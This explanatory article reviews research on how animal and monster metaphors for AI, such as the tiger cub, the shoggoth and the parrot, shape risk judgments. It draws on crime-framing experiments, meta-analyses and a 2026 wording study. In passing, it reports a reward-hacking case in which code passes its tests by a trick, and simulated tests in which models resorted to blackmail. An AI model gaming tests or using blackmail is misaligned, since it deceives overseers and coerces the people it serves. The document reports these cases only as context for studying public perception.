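# How predator and animal metaphors for AI shape practitioner and public risk judgments

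## How an animal or monster image can change a judgment of risk

People who build artificial intelligence, warn about it or play down its dangers often describe it as an animal or a monster. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has compared it to a tiger cub. Engineers draw language models as a shoggoth, a shapeless creature from horror fiction, and critics call these models parrots. Psychologists and communication researchers have long studied how such comparisons affect what people believe and want done, but mostly for other subjects, such as crime, cancer and wildfire.

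Take two sentences about the same chatbot:

- "This system is a tiger cub."
- "This system is a text predictor."

The reader supplies conclusions that neither sentence states. A reader who accepts the first sentence will probably conclude that the system is harmless today but will later be far stronger than its owner, and that one day it will attack, because that is in a tiger's nature and its keeper's affection will not prevent it. To this reader, the sensible course is to cage the tiger or not keep one, and the keeper is to blame if somebody gets hurt. A reader who accepts the second sentence will probably conclude that a text predictor only produces text, has no motives, and can be stopped by anyone who closes the window. This reader would probably blame a bad result on whoever sold the system or relied on it.

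In their encyclopedia entry *Metaphor*, Flusberg and Matlock (2026) call the thing being described the target and the thing that describes it the source. Here the target is the chatbot and the source is a young tiger. An entailment is a conclusion about the target that the metaphor invites, such as "it must be caged". Readers apply only part of what they know about the source to the target, so they don't conclude that the chatbot has stripes. Two frightening sources can also suggest different remedies. According to UC Merced's *Igniting Our Response to Wildfires*, war language can make every fire look like an invader to keep out at all costs, although controlled burns reduce the fuel for worse fires. Describing fire as a beast suggests clearing brush, because a beast goes away when its food runs out.

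Researchers disagree about how deeply metaphor shapes thought. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued in 1980 that people generally understand abstract things in terms of concrete ones, such as love in terms of journeys. Flusberg and Matlock report that critics think the theory relies too heavily on patterns in language as evidence about thought. One rival account holds that people interpret a new metaphor as an analogy, matching part to part, but treat a familiar one simply as a category. On that account, people have to work out what "shoggoth" means when they first hear it, while "parrot" has long been an ordinary word for someone who repeats without understanding.

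### Wording and content

Framing means presenting an issue so that some of its features stand out. A writer can do this by keeping the facts and changing the words. *The Psychology of Framing*, a review by Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), gives the example of ground beef, which people rate as less greasy and better tasting when the label says "75% lean" than when it says "25% fat". A writer can also present different considerations. In one experiment, students who read about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally at their university in a story about free speech were more tolerant of the rally than students who read about it in a story about public safety.

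An animal metaphor can change both the wording of a description and what it claims. Calling an AI system a "tiger cub" implies that it will grow up to be dangerous, which "text predictor" does not. If researchers gave each description to a different group and one group came away more worried, they couldn't tell whether the animal image or the added claim had caused the difference.

Matlock, Coe and Westerling (2017), in *Monster wildfires and metaphor in risk communication*, came closer to isolating the effect of the word. They asked 151 students to imagine smoke 20 miles away and a television report of either a "major wildfire" or a "monster wildfire"; the rest of the text was the same. The "monster" group guessed on average that 2,097 acres would burn, and the "major" group guessed 103. In the "monster" group, 91% said they would evacuate, compared with 79% in the "major" group. The "monster"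 group also guessed more deaths, 59 compared with 4, but the guesses varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. In a companion study, 101 students read a longer passage in which the monster "swallowed" houses. All four measures differed significantly, and 100% of the "monster" group said they would evacuate, compared with 90% of the other group.

The evacuation answers, which moved by about ten points, are a safer guide than the very large acreage figures. Students could enter any number of acres, and a few extreme guesses can shift an average substantially. "Monster" can also mean "very large", so some students may have pictured a bigger fire rather than a creature. All of them already knew that wildfires are dangerous, so it is unclear whether the word would have as much effect for a hazard whose existence people dispute, as they do with AI.

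A text can also use a metaphor without using its words. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) gives the example of election coverage that focuses on who is ahead in the polls, which treats the election as a race even without phrases like "neck and neck". Similarly, an article about an AI's containment, handlers and escape would treat the AI as a captive animal without mentioning one. The paper's meta-analysis pooled 91 studies with 34,783 participants and found that metaphorical words and metaphorical concepts both shifted political beliefs and attitudes, but concepts shifted them more. Some of that difference may come from the content, since a story about the polls also contains different facts from a story about policy.

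The average effects of metaphor are small. Flusberg and colleagues list three meta-analyses, with averages of r = 0.07, r = 0.09 and d = 0.11. Here r is the strength of an association and d is the difference between groups in standard deviations; an r of 0.1 or a d of 0.2 counts as small. The first meta-analysis found a much larger effect, r = 0.42, when a message used a single new metaphor early on for a familiar subject. Comparing AI to a tiger cub in the first line of an interview meets most of those conditions, though AI is not a familiar subject for everyone.

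### Routes from image to judgment

Psychologists have proposed several ways a metaphor could cause these shifts, and more than one can affect the same reader.

The best-supported mechanism is transferred inference. People build a mental model of what they read about and fill its gaps with what they know about the thing it is compared to. The best-known test is the experiment that described crime as a beast or a virus. Flusberg and colleagues describe another, in which people who read about a man's "battle" with cancer agreed more with fatalistic statements about the disease than people who read about his "journey", possibly because battles can end in surrender. People who talk of battling cancer presumably mean to encourage the patient, so speakers do not fully control what their audience infers from a metaphor. The effect is larger when the proposed remedy continues the metaphor. In a study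 that described political deadlock as war or as theater, the remedy that matched the metaphor had an advantage of 13.4% when its wording continued the metaphor and 7.8% when it did not. Calling AI a "tiger cub" would therefore probably increase support more for a proposal that uses the word "cage" than for one about licensing.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that people attribute different mental abilities to the models when they are presented as companions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Petersen and Almor in which describing an AI system as an agent or as an instrument affected how people divided responsibility for harm between the system and its creators.

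An animal or monster image may also change a judgment of risk by causing fear. One meta-analysis cited in the review by Flusberg and colleagues found that appeals to fear reliably change attitudes, intentions and behavior. But strong images can have the opposite of their intended effect. A far-right message about a "plague" of immigrants made its readers more favorable to immigration. An audience that finds "monster" overwrought might likewise reject the speaker's view.

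A vivid message is concrete, emotionally engaging and easy to picture. Vividness should affect judgments of risk because people tend to judge how common a thing is by how easily examples come to mind, and a mauling is easier to picture than a badly chosen training objective. The evidence for this explanation is thinner. In the Klan experiment, researchers timed how fast students recognized words such as "liberty" and "danger" and found that the news story had not made matching ideas come to mind more easily. The weight that students gave to free speech and public order accounted for the difference instead. Matlock and colleagues suggest vividness, fear and mental simulation as explanations for their monster effect, but tested none of them.

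Memorability also matters because it affects which images reach a large audience. Freire and colleagues cite the anthropologist Pascal Boyer, who held that images of things with human-like minds spread well because people are used to explaining behavior by beliefs and desires. They also cite Justin Barrett's proposal that people detect agents too readily, since mistaking a bush for a predator is less dangerous than missing a predator behind the bush. If that is right, an image of a creature with intentions spreads more easily than an accurate account of a training procedure, whether or not the image is true. Such an image could have a large total effect if many people repeat it, even if it changes each person's judgment only slightly.

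Finally, listeners can learn something about a speaker from their choice of image. In one study, conservatives were less likely to oppose an environmental policy when the style of the argument led them to think a fellow conservative had proposed it. Someone who says "stochastic parrot" or "shoggoth" probably reveals which side of the AI debate they read, and listeners may respond more to that side than to the image. This point about AI is an inference from party politics.

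### Animals among the other images of AI

Matthijs Maas collected 55 images of AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review for people who work on policy. He sorts them into five themes: what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for, and what side effects it has. The creatures fall under different themes. Maas lists the alien, such as the shoggoth, and the supernatural entity, a god or demon, under what AI is. He links the alien with incomprehensibility and deception, and the supernatural entity with a force beyond human control. He lists the stochastic parrot under how AI works, next to "autocomplete on steroids". The parrot image draws attention to bias, mimicry and fundamental limits.

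Maas lists "animal" among the terms for how people relate to AI, alongside tools and slaves. The term suggests something that can act independently to some extent but is less competent than a human, and it raises questions about cruelty, rights and who pays for the damage. Maas has no entry for a predator or a stronger species. The closest is "next evolutionary stage or successor".

He argues that images matter for policy from a technology's design through to legal disputes about it. An image can affect what engineers want to build, as when the phrase "computer on wheels" helped keep them interested in electric cars during a slump. It can also affect which academic disciplines study a technology's risks. It can put an issue on the agenda, as descriptions of gruesome injuries did for the campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines, though the same approach did less against "killer robots".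 When officials are drafting rules, calling AI a "product" steers them towards product-safety law, which may miss dangers that arise during development. Lawyers also reach different conclusions about whether an autonomous weapon is legal depending on whether they compare it to a gun, a soldier, a child soldier or an animal in combat. These are historical cases and scholars' interpretations, so they show how an image could influence policy but not how much it did.

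Maas declines to rank the images because he thinks a metaphor cannot be "wrong", only more or less suitable for a purpose. He also warns that an analogy can ascribe features to a technology that it does not have. For animal images the warning is more useful, because calling AI a tiger can suggest that "it will come to want to hurt people", and whether that claim is true is worth arguing over in a way that the metaphor itself is not.

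The animal images differ most in what they claim about strength and motive:

| Image | Strength | Motive | What it recommends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predator | Enough to kill | Wants to harm | Cage it or get rid of it |
| Stronger species | Far beyond human | Has its own aims and is indifferent to people | Do not create it, or make sure that it cares |
| Hidden monster | Unknown, perhaps more than it shows | Unknown, behind a friendly surface | Distrust good behavior and look underneath |
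| Trainable pet | Limited | Wants rewards and can become loyal | Train it well and supervise it |
| Mindless mimic | Imitation without understanding | None | Do not rely on it; watch the people who sell it |

Some images fit more than one row, such as the tiger cub, a pet that grows into a predator. The distinction between the first two rows matters most for an argument about risk, because evidence that AI systems bear no malice would greatly weaken the predator image but not the image of an indifferent species. An indifferent species can do harm without malice, as builders do when they pour concrete over an anthill.

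### How developers make a language model

Checking such claims takes some knowledge of where a model's behavior comes from. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and penalize poor predictions. The penalty, or loss, for one token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the text reads "the keeper fed the tiger" and the model gave "tiger" a probability of 0.20, the loss is 1.61; at 0.25 it would be 1.39. Gradient descent is the method for getting from the first figure towards the second. A computer works out, for every parameter at once, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves each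 a small step that way:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the loss

Then it repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody writes down the rules that the model ends up using. The procedure is a form of optimization, which is any process that searches for or selects whatever scores highest on some measure. The measure here is prediction, so "text predictor" describes this stage well.

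Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of good answers, using the same method as in pretraining. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score may come from a second model that predicts which answer human raters would prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Both are proxies for what people want. Code that passes the tests by a trick gets the same reward as code that does the job, so the update reinforces both equally. After release, the parameters usually stay fixed until the company trains a new version.

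An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal over several steps. To make one from a language model, developers connect the model to other software in a loop. The model writes a command, a program carries it out, the result goes back into the model's input, and the model writes the next command. Freire and colleagues prefer the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy while people still set its objectives and limits. The model still produces only text, but some of that text is commands that make other software delete files or send email.

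## Crime as a beast or a virus: the experiment, its replications and the size of the effect

Psychologists have tested predator metaphors' effect on policy choices most thoroughly for crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) began by asking 28 people what a city should do about a real wild beast or a real virus. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it, while everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading, for example by developing a vaccine or teaching better hygiene. If readers carry these conclusions over to crime, calling it a beast should increase support for policing and punishment, and calling it a virus should increase support for social reform.

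### The city of Addison

The researchers then gave 485 students in California a short report about crime in Addison, a fictional city. Half the students read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" Addison and was "lurking in" every neighborhood. The other half read that it was a "virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighborhood. Both groups read that crimes had risen from 46,177 in 2004 to more than 55,000 in 2007, and murders from 330 to over 500. The students wrote down what Addison should do. Two coders, who did not know which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, harsher penalties, new jails) and reform (a better economy, better schools). In the beast group, 74% of the answers favored enforcement, compared with 56% in the virus group.

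In a second experiment, 253 people recruited online read texts that differed by only one word: "Crime is a beast ravaging the city of Addison" or "Crime is a virus ravaging the city of Addison". In the beast group, 71% of the answers proposed enforcement, compared with 54% in the virus group. Nearly a third of the participants had only asked for more police, which is ambiguous because officers also deter crime and work with young people. When the researchers sorted those answers by what each person had said a police officer is for, enforcement's share fell to 59% in the beast group and 37% in the virus group.

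Two experiments in which the words had no effect help narrow down the explanation. In one, people wrote a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that contained neither word. Enforcement made up 64% of the answers after "beast" and 65% after "virus", so readers apparently had to apply the animal to crime, not just have it in mind. In the other, the researchers moved the metaphor from the first sentence of the report to the end. People chose which of four areas to investigate. When the metaphor came first, 40% of the beast group and 22% of the virus group chose the police or the prisons, but when it came last, the difference disappeared. The researchers concluded that an early metaphor changes how people read what follows. For instance, a reader thinking of an attacking animal understands "defense systems" differently from a reader thinking of an infection.

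Few participants thought the metaphor had influenced them. When the researchers asked which part of the report had mattered most, 3% of the students named the metaphor, as did 7% to 15% of participants in the online experiments. Most named the crime statistics, which were the same for everyone.

People may have cited the statistics because they wanted to look rational. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, therefore tested memory by asking people to fill in the missing word in "Crime is a _____ ravaging the city of Addison". Only 47% remembered the word or something close to it. The metaphor had about the same effect on those who had forgotten it, 56% of whom chose a policy that matched their metaphor, compared with 54% of those who remembered. This is reasonable evidence that the effect does not depend on deliberate reasoning from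 the metaphor, although someone can notice a word while reading and forget it minutes later.

The 2013 experiments also replaced the open question with a list, because voters usually choose between existing proposals. The options were more street patrols, longer prison sentences, better education with after-school programs, and welfare and jobs. Two of the three experiments added neighborhood watches with community outreach. Across 939 people, 42% of the beast group put an enforcement policy first, compared with 31% of the virus group.

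That gap is smaller than in 2011, and it undercuts a comparison from the earlier paper. The researchers had written that the metaphor made a bigger difference than party did, with 18 to 22 percentage points between beast and virus and 8 or 9 between Republicans and everybody else. In the 2013 data, 55% of Republicans chose enforcement, compared with about a third of Democrats and Independents. That party gap of about 22 points was twice the size of the metaphor gap. Republicans also seemed less influenced by the metaphor. Democrats and Independents were 12 to 13 points more likely to choose enforcement after reading "beast", while Republicans were 3 points less likely. But only 155 Republicans took part, and the difference became statistically significant only when the researchers added the 2011 data.

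### Four experiments without an effect

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, repeated the list version four times and found no effect of the metaphor in any of them.

Steen and colleagues doubted that the original texts tested only a single word. After the opening sentence, Addison goes from being "in good shape" to having weakened "defense systems", and it has to "regain its strength". Readers can connect these phrases with a disease or an animal attack. Steen and colleagues therefore wrote a second version in plainer language, in which the city was once "secure" and must now "improve its policies". They also added a text that called crime a "problem", because a difference between the beast and virus groups cannot show which word influenced people. In the first two experiments, they asked people for their preferences both before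 and after they read the text.

The first experiment had 253 Dutch participants and used the real city of Almere. The other three took place in the United States, with 259, 252 and 1,026 participants. Each person's score was the number of enforcement policies among their top two choices. In the largest experiment, the average was 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for the plainer "problem", so the wording made little difference. Among first choices alone, 53% of the beast group and 55% of the virus group chose enforcement, a slight difference in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

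Support for enforcement rose after people read about crime, whether the text called it a beast or a virus. The average score went from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the first American experiment, where the beast and virus groups ended up 0.01 apart. Some of this rise may be a sensible response to a change in the question, because people first ranked policies for the top ten cities in their country and then for one city where crime had just risen sharply. There was also no comparison group that read about something else. Still, the result is a warning for research on AI that an alarming report may change people's preferences much more than the noun in its first sentence does.

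The first three experiments had too few participants to detect a small effect reliably. The researchers calculated that each had less than a 30% chance of doing so, and they designed the fourth to fix this.

### The dispute over neighborhood watches

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, attributed the null result to one policy, the neighborhood watch. For their earlier work, 35 people had rated each policy from 0 (all reform) to 100 (all enforcement). Neighborhood watches scored 59, so Steen and colleagues counted them as enforcement. In 2014, a new group of 242 people rated them 37 and tended to match them with the virus rather than the beast. Ratings of the other four policies hardly changed.

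Thibodeau and Boroditsky then combined part of the data from Steen's largest experiment with data from 526 new participants, for a total of 876. Under the old sorting, the virus group appeared to favor enforcement more than the beast group did, the reverse of what the theory predicts. When they counted neighborhood watches as reform, 34.0% of the beast group and 29.6% of the virus group chose enforcement, a difference in the predicted direction.

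The new ratings are a good reason to move neighborhood watches to the other category. But the effect came from that policy alone, which 32% of the virus group chose, compared with 20% of the beast group. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the other four policies, and the beast group if anything chose welfare and jobs more often (24% against 18%), which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Because the direction of the result depends on how researchers classify one ambiguous answer, it needs a test without that answer. Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran one in which 521 people chose between more street patrols and better education. In the beast group, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of the virus group, a difference that was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.039).

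They also objected to the use of "problem" as a neutral control. They asked 248 people how severe each description made crime seem, from 0 to 100. "Beast" averaged 80 and "virus" 78, but "problem" only 58, so replacing a metaphor with "problem" also makes the situation sound less serious. "Horrific problem" matched the metaphors in severity, at 81, but people considered it a much more common way of talking. The objection is sound if the aim is to isolate the effect of the metaphor itself. It matters less to a speaker deciding whether to call AI a tiger, who needs a comparison with the ordinary words they would otherwise use, and those are usually less dramatic.

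"Beast" and "virus" sounded about equally bad in the severity ratings, so alarm is unlikely to explain why their readers preferred different policies. The Addison experiments measured what people wanted done about crime, which is only one part of a risk judgment. Participants did not estimate how likely a crime was or how much harm it would cause.

Side by side, the main comparisons look like this:

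| Experiment | People | Task | "Beast": enforcement | "Virus": enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, students | 485 | Propose a solution | 74% | 56% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, online | 253 | Propose a solution | 71% | 54% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013, three experiments | 939 | Choose from four or five policies | 42% | 31% |
| Steen and colleagues, 2014, largest experiment | 697 (without the "problem" group) | Rank five policies | 53% | 55% |
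| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, two options | 521 | Choose patrols or education | 61% | 53% |

Overall support for enforcement varies a good deal with the task and the sample, so only the gaps between the last two columns are comparable across experiments. These gaps are smaller in the later experiments.

### The German replication

In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) revisited the first experiment and the question it left open. They analyzed answers from 115 students and graduates. Half had read a metaphor ("crime is a beast") and half a simile ("crime is like a beast"), and within each half some read about a beast and others about a virus.

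Christmann and Göhring call their result a successful replication, but the evidence for that is weak. About a quarter of the answers contained as much reform as enforcement. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky had split such answers evenly between the two categories, but Christmann and Göhring left them out. In the remaining 85 answers, the beast group favored enforcement more than the virus group did, but the difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction (p = 0.034). When they included the mixed answers, as the 2011 study had, the difference was no longer significant. Among participants who read the similes, the beast and virus groups did not differ.

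Preregistration would help with this kind of dispute because it requires researchers to publish their rules for sorting the answers before they collect any. FORRT's *Metaphors We Think With*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the German study as the only replication of the 2011 paper and records it as successful based on the study's abstract. The entry omits the four experiments by Steen and colleagues, so it is weak evidence about whether anyone has run a preregistered replication.

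### Averages over many metaphors

Meta-analyses pool the results of many experiments, so they depend less on any one list of policies. Sopory and Dillard (2002), in *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, compared metaphorical messages with literal ones and found an average effect on attitudes of r = 0.07. They also weighed six explanations and found most support for the idea that a metaphor helps people organize a message. That would fit the Addison result on timing, since a metaphor in the last sentence comes too late to help people do this. Metaphors made almost no difference to how people judged the speaker's competence or character.

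The r = 0.42 under the best conditions comes from the same meta-analysis, but a well-placed "tiger" is unlikely to have an effect that large. The Addison text comes close to those conditions, with one metaphor, in the first sentence, about a subject that everybody knows. "Beast" is also a fairly fresh word for crime, which people rated 33 out of 100 for how common it sounded. Yet the effect in the two-option experiment was only 0.09 on a comparable scale, even though that experiment compared two metaphors, which ought to produce a wider gap than comparing one metaphor with plain language.

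A later meta-analysis of studies from 2001 to 2015 found an average effect of r = 0.09. In the meta-analysis of political studies that separated metaphorical words from concepts, the average effect was d = 0.04 for words and d = 0.22 for concepts. It included the experiments by Steen and colleagues but not the 2011 Addison experiments, which had no literal version to compare with.

In the political studies, metaphorical words had almost no effect on attitudes, such as support for a policy (d = 0.03), but a larger one on beliefs, such as how threatening something is or who is to blame (d = 0.27). The second figure is uncertain because only 16 studies of metaphorical words measured beliefs. If it is roughly right, metaphorical words affect policy choices, which the Addison experiments measured, less than they affect beliefs, and calling AI a predator might change people's estimate of the danger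 more than their choice of policy.

Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong (2022), in *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support*, point out that the effects in these meta-analyses vary. Some metaphors make a text more persuasive, others have no effect, and a few make it less persuasive. The average of r = 0.09 is therefore only a reasonable starting guess for the effect of an untested metaphor.

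### What r = 0.09 means in practice

To convert r into d for two groups of equal size, one calculates

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.18 / 0.996 ≈ 0.18

Suppose the public is evenly split on a proposal to stop companies from training larger AI models. An r of 0.09 then means that about 54.5% of people who read the metaphor support the proposal, compared with 45.5% of those who read the plain version. That nine-point gap would be enough to decide a close vote. The same r means a smaller gap when opinion is lopsided. If about 90% of people already agree, the gap is roughly five points.

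Detecting such an effect takes a large experiment. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of finding the effect if it exists (80% power), the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / 0.0324 ≈ 485

or nearly a thousand people in all. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people. For d = 0.04, the average for metaphorical words in politics, each group would need about 9,800.

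By this standard, every Addison experiment that compared single words had too few participants. The largest one by Steen and colleagues had 358 people in the beast group and 339 in the virus group, which gave it about a 66% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.18. The two-option experiment had slightly more than a 50% chance, and the German one had at most about a 25% chance.

We would expect mixed results if the effect is real but small, and roughly the same results if there were no effect and researchers had some freedom in sorting the answers. The two-option experiment slightly favours a small effect, because it left almost nothing to sort. The gaps of 17 or 18 points from 2011 are probably too large, and citing them as the normal effect of a metaphor means relying on the top of the range.

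Published claims about metaphors in politics are often stronger than this. Boeynaems, Burgers and colleagues (2017), in *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion*, reviewed 109 studies by critical discourse analysts, who interpret the metaphors in real political texts, and experimenters, who measure how people respond to metaphors. The analysts typically reported strong effects in the direction of the metaphor, and the experimenters did so less often. The analysts also chose more negative and extreme metaphors, which the reviewers think explains part of the disagreement. They think the difference in methods may explain another part. An experiment with a mild "beast" metaphor may therefore underestimate the effect of a lurid image of AI, but interpreting the text alone does not measure that effect either.

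### From Addison to AI

The Addison design would be easy to adapt to AI. One group would read that AI is a tiger, another would read something else, and both would choose from a list of policies. The crime experiments suggest that the tiger group would lean towards containment by a few points, that the metaphor would have more effect at the start of the text than at the end, and that few people would mention it afterwards. This is an inference from research on another subject, but the mechanism that Thibodeau and Boroditsky propose is not specific to crime, because it requires only that people know how to deal with a dangerous animal.

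The choice of comparison text would matter a good deal. "Virus" would be a poor choice because computer viruses are real and some readers would take the sentence literally. Comparing the tiger with "tool" would probably produce a wider gap than comparing it with "alien", but neither comparison would show how much of the gap was due to the tiger metaphor.

It is harder to say whether the effect would be larger or smaller for AI than for crime. Crime is familiar, and Americans were divided by party over how to deal with it long before they read about Addison. Steen and colleagues suggest that metaphors may matter only when people need them to understand a subject, in which case they should matter more for AI. But Sopory and Dillard found the largest effects for familiar subjects, which suggests a smaller effect for AI, since a reader who knows little about it may not see what the tiger stands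 for.

Ahrens and colleagues tested metaphors on a conflict between two invented countries, about which readers could have no prior opinion. They read that a region would be "trapped", "entangled" or "involved" in war, and then judged whether the United Nations should send troops. New metaphors such as "entangled" affected support indirectly, by changing how people rated the text. People who rated it more highly also supported intervention more. The experimenters controlled the wording but not the ratings, so the link between ratings and support could partly reflect people liking a text because they agreed with it.

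The weaker effect among Republicans suggests that metaphors have less influence on people who have already made up their minds about a subject. Many people who build or regulate AI have done so, and comparing AI to a tiger might sway them less than it sways the public. The Addison experiments cannot confirm this, because their participants were students and members of online panels rather than police chiefs or city officials. People who train models for a living also have other ways to describe them, and Flusberg and colleagues, in a review of framing that Thibodeau co-wrote, note that framing effects are not inevitable because people can always reframe an issue for themselves.

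For an experiment about AI, the list of policies would be the hardest part to get right. Most people can see that longer prison sentences fit the description of crime as a beast. It is less clear whether they would see licensing or mandatory safety tests for AI as restraining a beast, as ordinary product regulation, or as something closer to public health. Researchers would have to ask a separate group how they classify the policies, and repeat this before each new experiment, since views of even neighborhood watches changed within about three years. Some of these difficulties disappear if researchers measure trust or perceived danger instead of policy choices, and vary the wording about AI itself, as one experiment did in 2026.

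## Changing only the wording: a 2026 experiment on descriptions of AI

Critics of how people talk about AI mostly object to anthropomorphic language rather than animal metaphors. Anthropomorphic language gives a machine human traits, as in sentences where a model "thinks", "understands" or "decides". According to *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), an article from the Brookings think tank, such wording can make users rely on AI too much, and in policy it can shift perceived agency away from developers and institutions. A month later, in June 2026, Hou, Hao, Park and Linzen published an experiment that tested claims of this kind on 815 people in the United States.

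### Five packets of reading

None of the participants had a computer science background. Each read a packet of seven or eight pages, adapted from three published articles, and answered three comprehension questions after each article. Two of the five packets were about language models and two were about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. Within each pair, one packet described the systems in human-like terms and the other covered the same material in plain terms. The fifth packet, which the researchers called "Doomsday", consisted of explicit warnings about AI.

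To make the plain versions, the researchers replaced verbs associated with human activity and described the AI as a tool somebody uses instead of as the one acting. For example, "AI is crafting content" becomes "AI is being used to produce content". One article describes models that fail at addition for a long time and then succeed. The models "all of a sudden have an epiphany" in the human-like version, while in the plain version their accuracy is "consistently low before all of a sudden improving".

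The researchers measured 13 outcomes by questioning participants before and after reading. These covered who is responsible when AI causes harm (the user, the developer or the AI itself), whether humans will lose control of AI, whether it will match or replace experts such as doctors and teachers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good or bad for society.

### The wording made little difference

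Hou and colleagues reported their results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor here compares how probable the data are if the wording has no effect with how probable they are if it has some effect. A factor of 7 for "no effect" means that the observed answers were seven times as probable if the wording made no difference as if it made some. The researchers treated factors above 3 as moderate evidence, above 10 as strong evidence, and between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive.

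Pooled over both technologies, the evidence favored no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, with factors between 3.8 and 9.2. It was inconclusive on whether AI will be as good as human teachers within 10 to 20 years. The factor for the developer's responsibility was 6.4 in favor of no effect, although the Brookings article suggests that this outcome would shift. The results were less clear for each technology alone, with seven outcomes favoring no effect for language models, ten for recommendation systems, and the rest inconclusive.

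Participants also wrote a few sentences describing a picture of someone talking to a chatbot, once before reading and once after. A language model counted the human-like phrases in their descriptions. For the packets about language models, the Bayes factor was about 18 in favor of no difference between people who had just read several pages about models that "think" and "learn" and people who had read the plain version.

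### What the warnings changed

Ninety-seven people read the warning packet, which combined an overview of catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and a report by the AI company Anthropic on simulated tests in which models resorted to blackmail. Afterward, they saw AI's effect on society as less positive (a Bayes factor of 147,324 for a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (a Bayes factor of 37). The researchers compared these answers only with the same readers' earlier ones and had no matching packet without the warnings.

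That is a problem for two of the three topics in the table below, because the questions about control and testing were different before and after. The question about society stayed the same. All five groups answered the same questions, though, so the other four packets can serve as a rough control. The table gives the average change on each five-point scale:

| Packet | Readers | Humans may lose control | Testing can make AI safe | AI is good for society |
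| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language models, human-like | 175 | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, plain | 162 | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like | 191 | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | 190 | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Warnings | 97 | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

On both testing and society, the people who read the warnings ended up about half a point lower than they would have if their answers had changed as the other groups' did. The two main findings therefore still hold after this comparison, and the change of questions does not explain the drop in confidence in testing.

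Belief in loss of control fell slightly after people read the warnings, from 3.21 to 3.07, but the researchers' test was inconclusive. It fell in every group, most likely because the later questions made stronger claims. Before reading, people judged whether AI can influence opinions, and afterwards they judged whether humans may become unable to turn it off. Those who read the warnings had the smallest fall and the highest final score, so the warnings probably did make people more worried about losing control than an article about how language models work did, although the researchers did not test that comparison.

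The same column shows that people who read about recommendation systems became much less worried about control than people who read about language models, whichever wording they saw.

The warnings also seem to have affected how people wrote. Hou and colleagues report strong evidence that readers of this packet used more human-like phrases afterwards, with a Bayes factor of "2,671". This may be a misprint for 2.671, since the other factors for the writing task have three decimal places, such as 2.893. A factor of 2.671 would be inconclusive. The number can't be checked against the appendix, whose tables of Bayes factors leave out the writing task.

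### How small an effect could the experiment miss?

A Bayes factor depends on how large researchers assume an effect would be if it existed. Hou and colleagues assumed effects of about half a point on a five-point scale. That is about as large as the effect of the warnings, and a large effect to expect from a change in verbs. When they halved the assumed size, the number of outcomes favoring no effect fell from seven to two for language models and from ten to three for recommendation systems. The others became inconclusive, and none came to favor an effect. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large immediate effect of wording, but weak evidence against a small one.

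A rough power calculation supports the same conclusion. Across both technologies, 366 people read human-like wording and 352 read plain wording. If the true effect were d = 0.18, about the average for metaphors in general, a simple comparison of groups this size would miss it about one time in three. A comparison using only the language-model packets would miss it about three times in five. With both technologies included, the comparison would detect an effect of d = 0.27, the size found for political metaphors' effect on beliefs, about 19 times in 20.

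Language models and loss of control are the combination closest to a fear of predators. For that combination, people who read human-like wording were slightly more worried than those who read plain wording, by 0.12 points (roughly d = 0.17). This could be a typical small effect or chance, and the result for recommendation systems went slightly the other way.

Even that small difference may not come from the verbs alone, because one edit removed a threat along with a human trait. In the human-like version of one article, an OpenAI team is working out how to stop a superintelligence "from going rogue". In the plain version, the team is looking for ways to ensure "predictable and reliable outcomes".

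The participants also read everything in one sitting, and 89% of them had already used a chatbot. Most had presumably seen AI described in human terms many times, and a few plainly worded pages might not undo any effect of that. Hou and colleagues do not rule out that such language has an effect through gradual, repeated exposure.

### Earlier experiments on trust and blame

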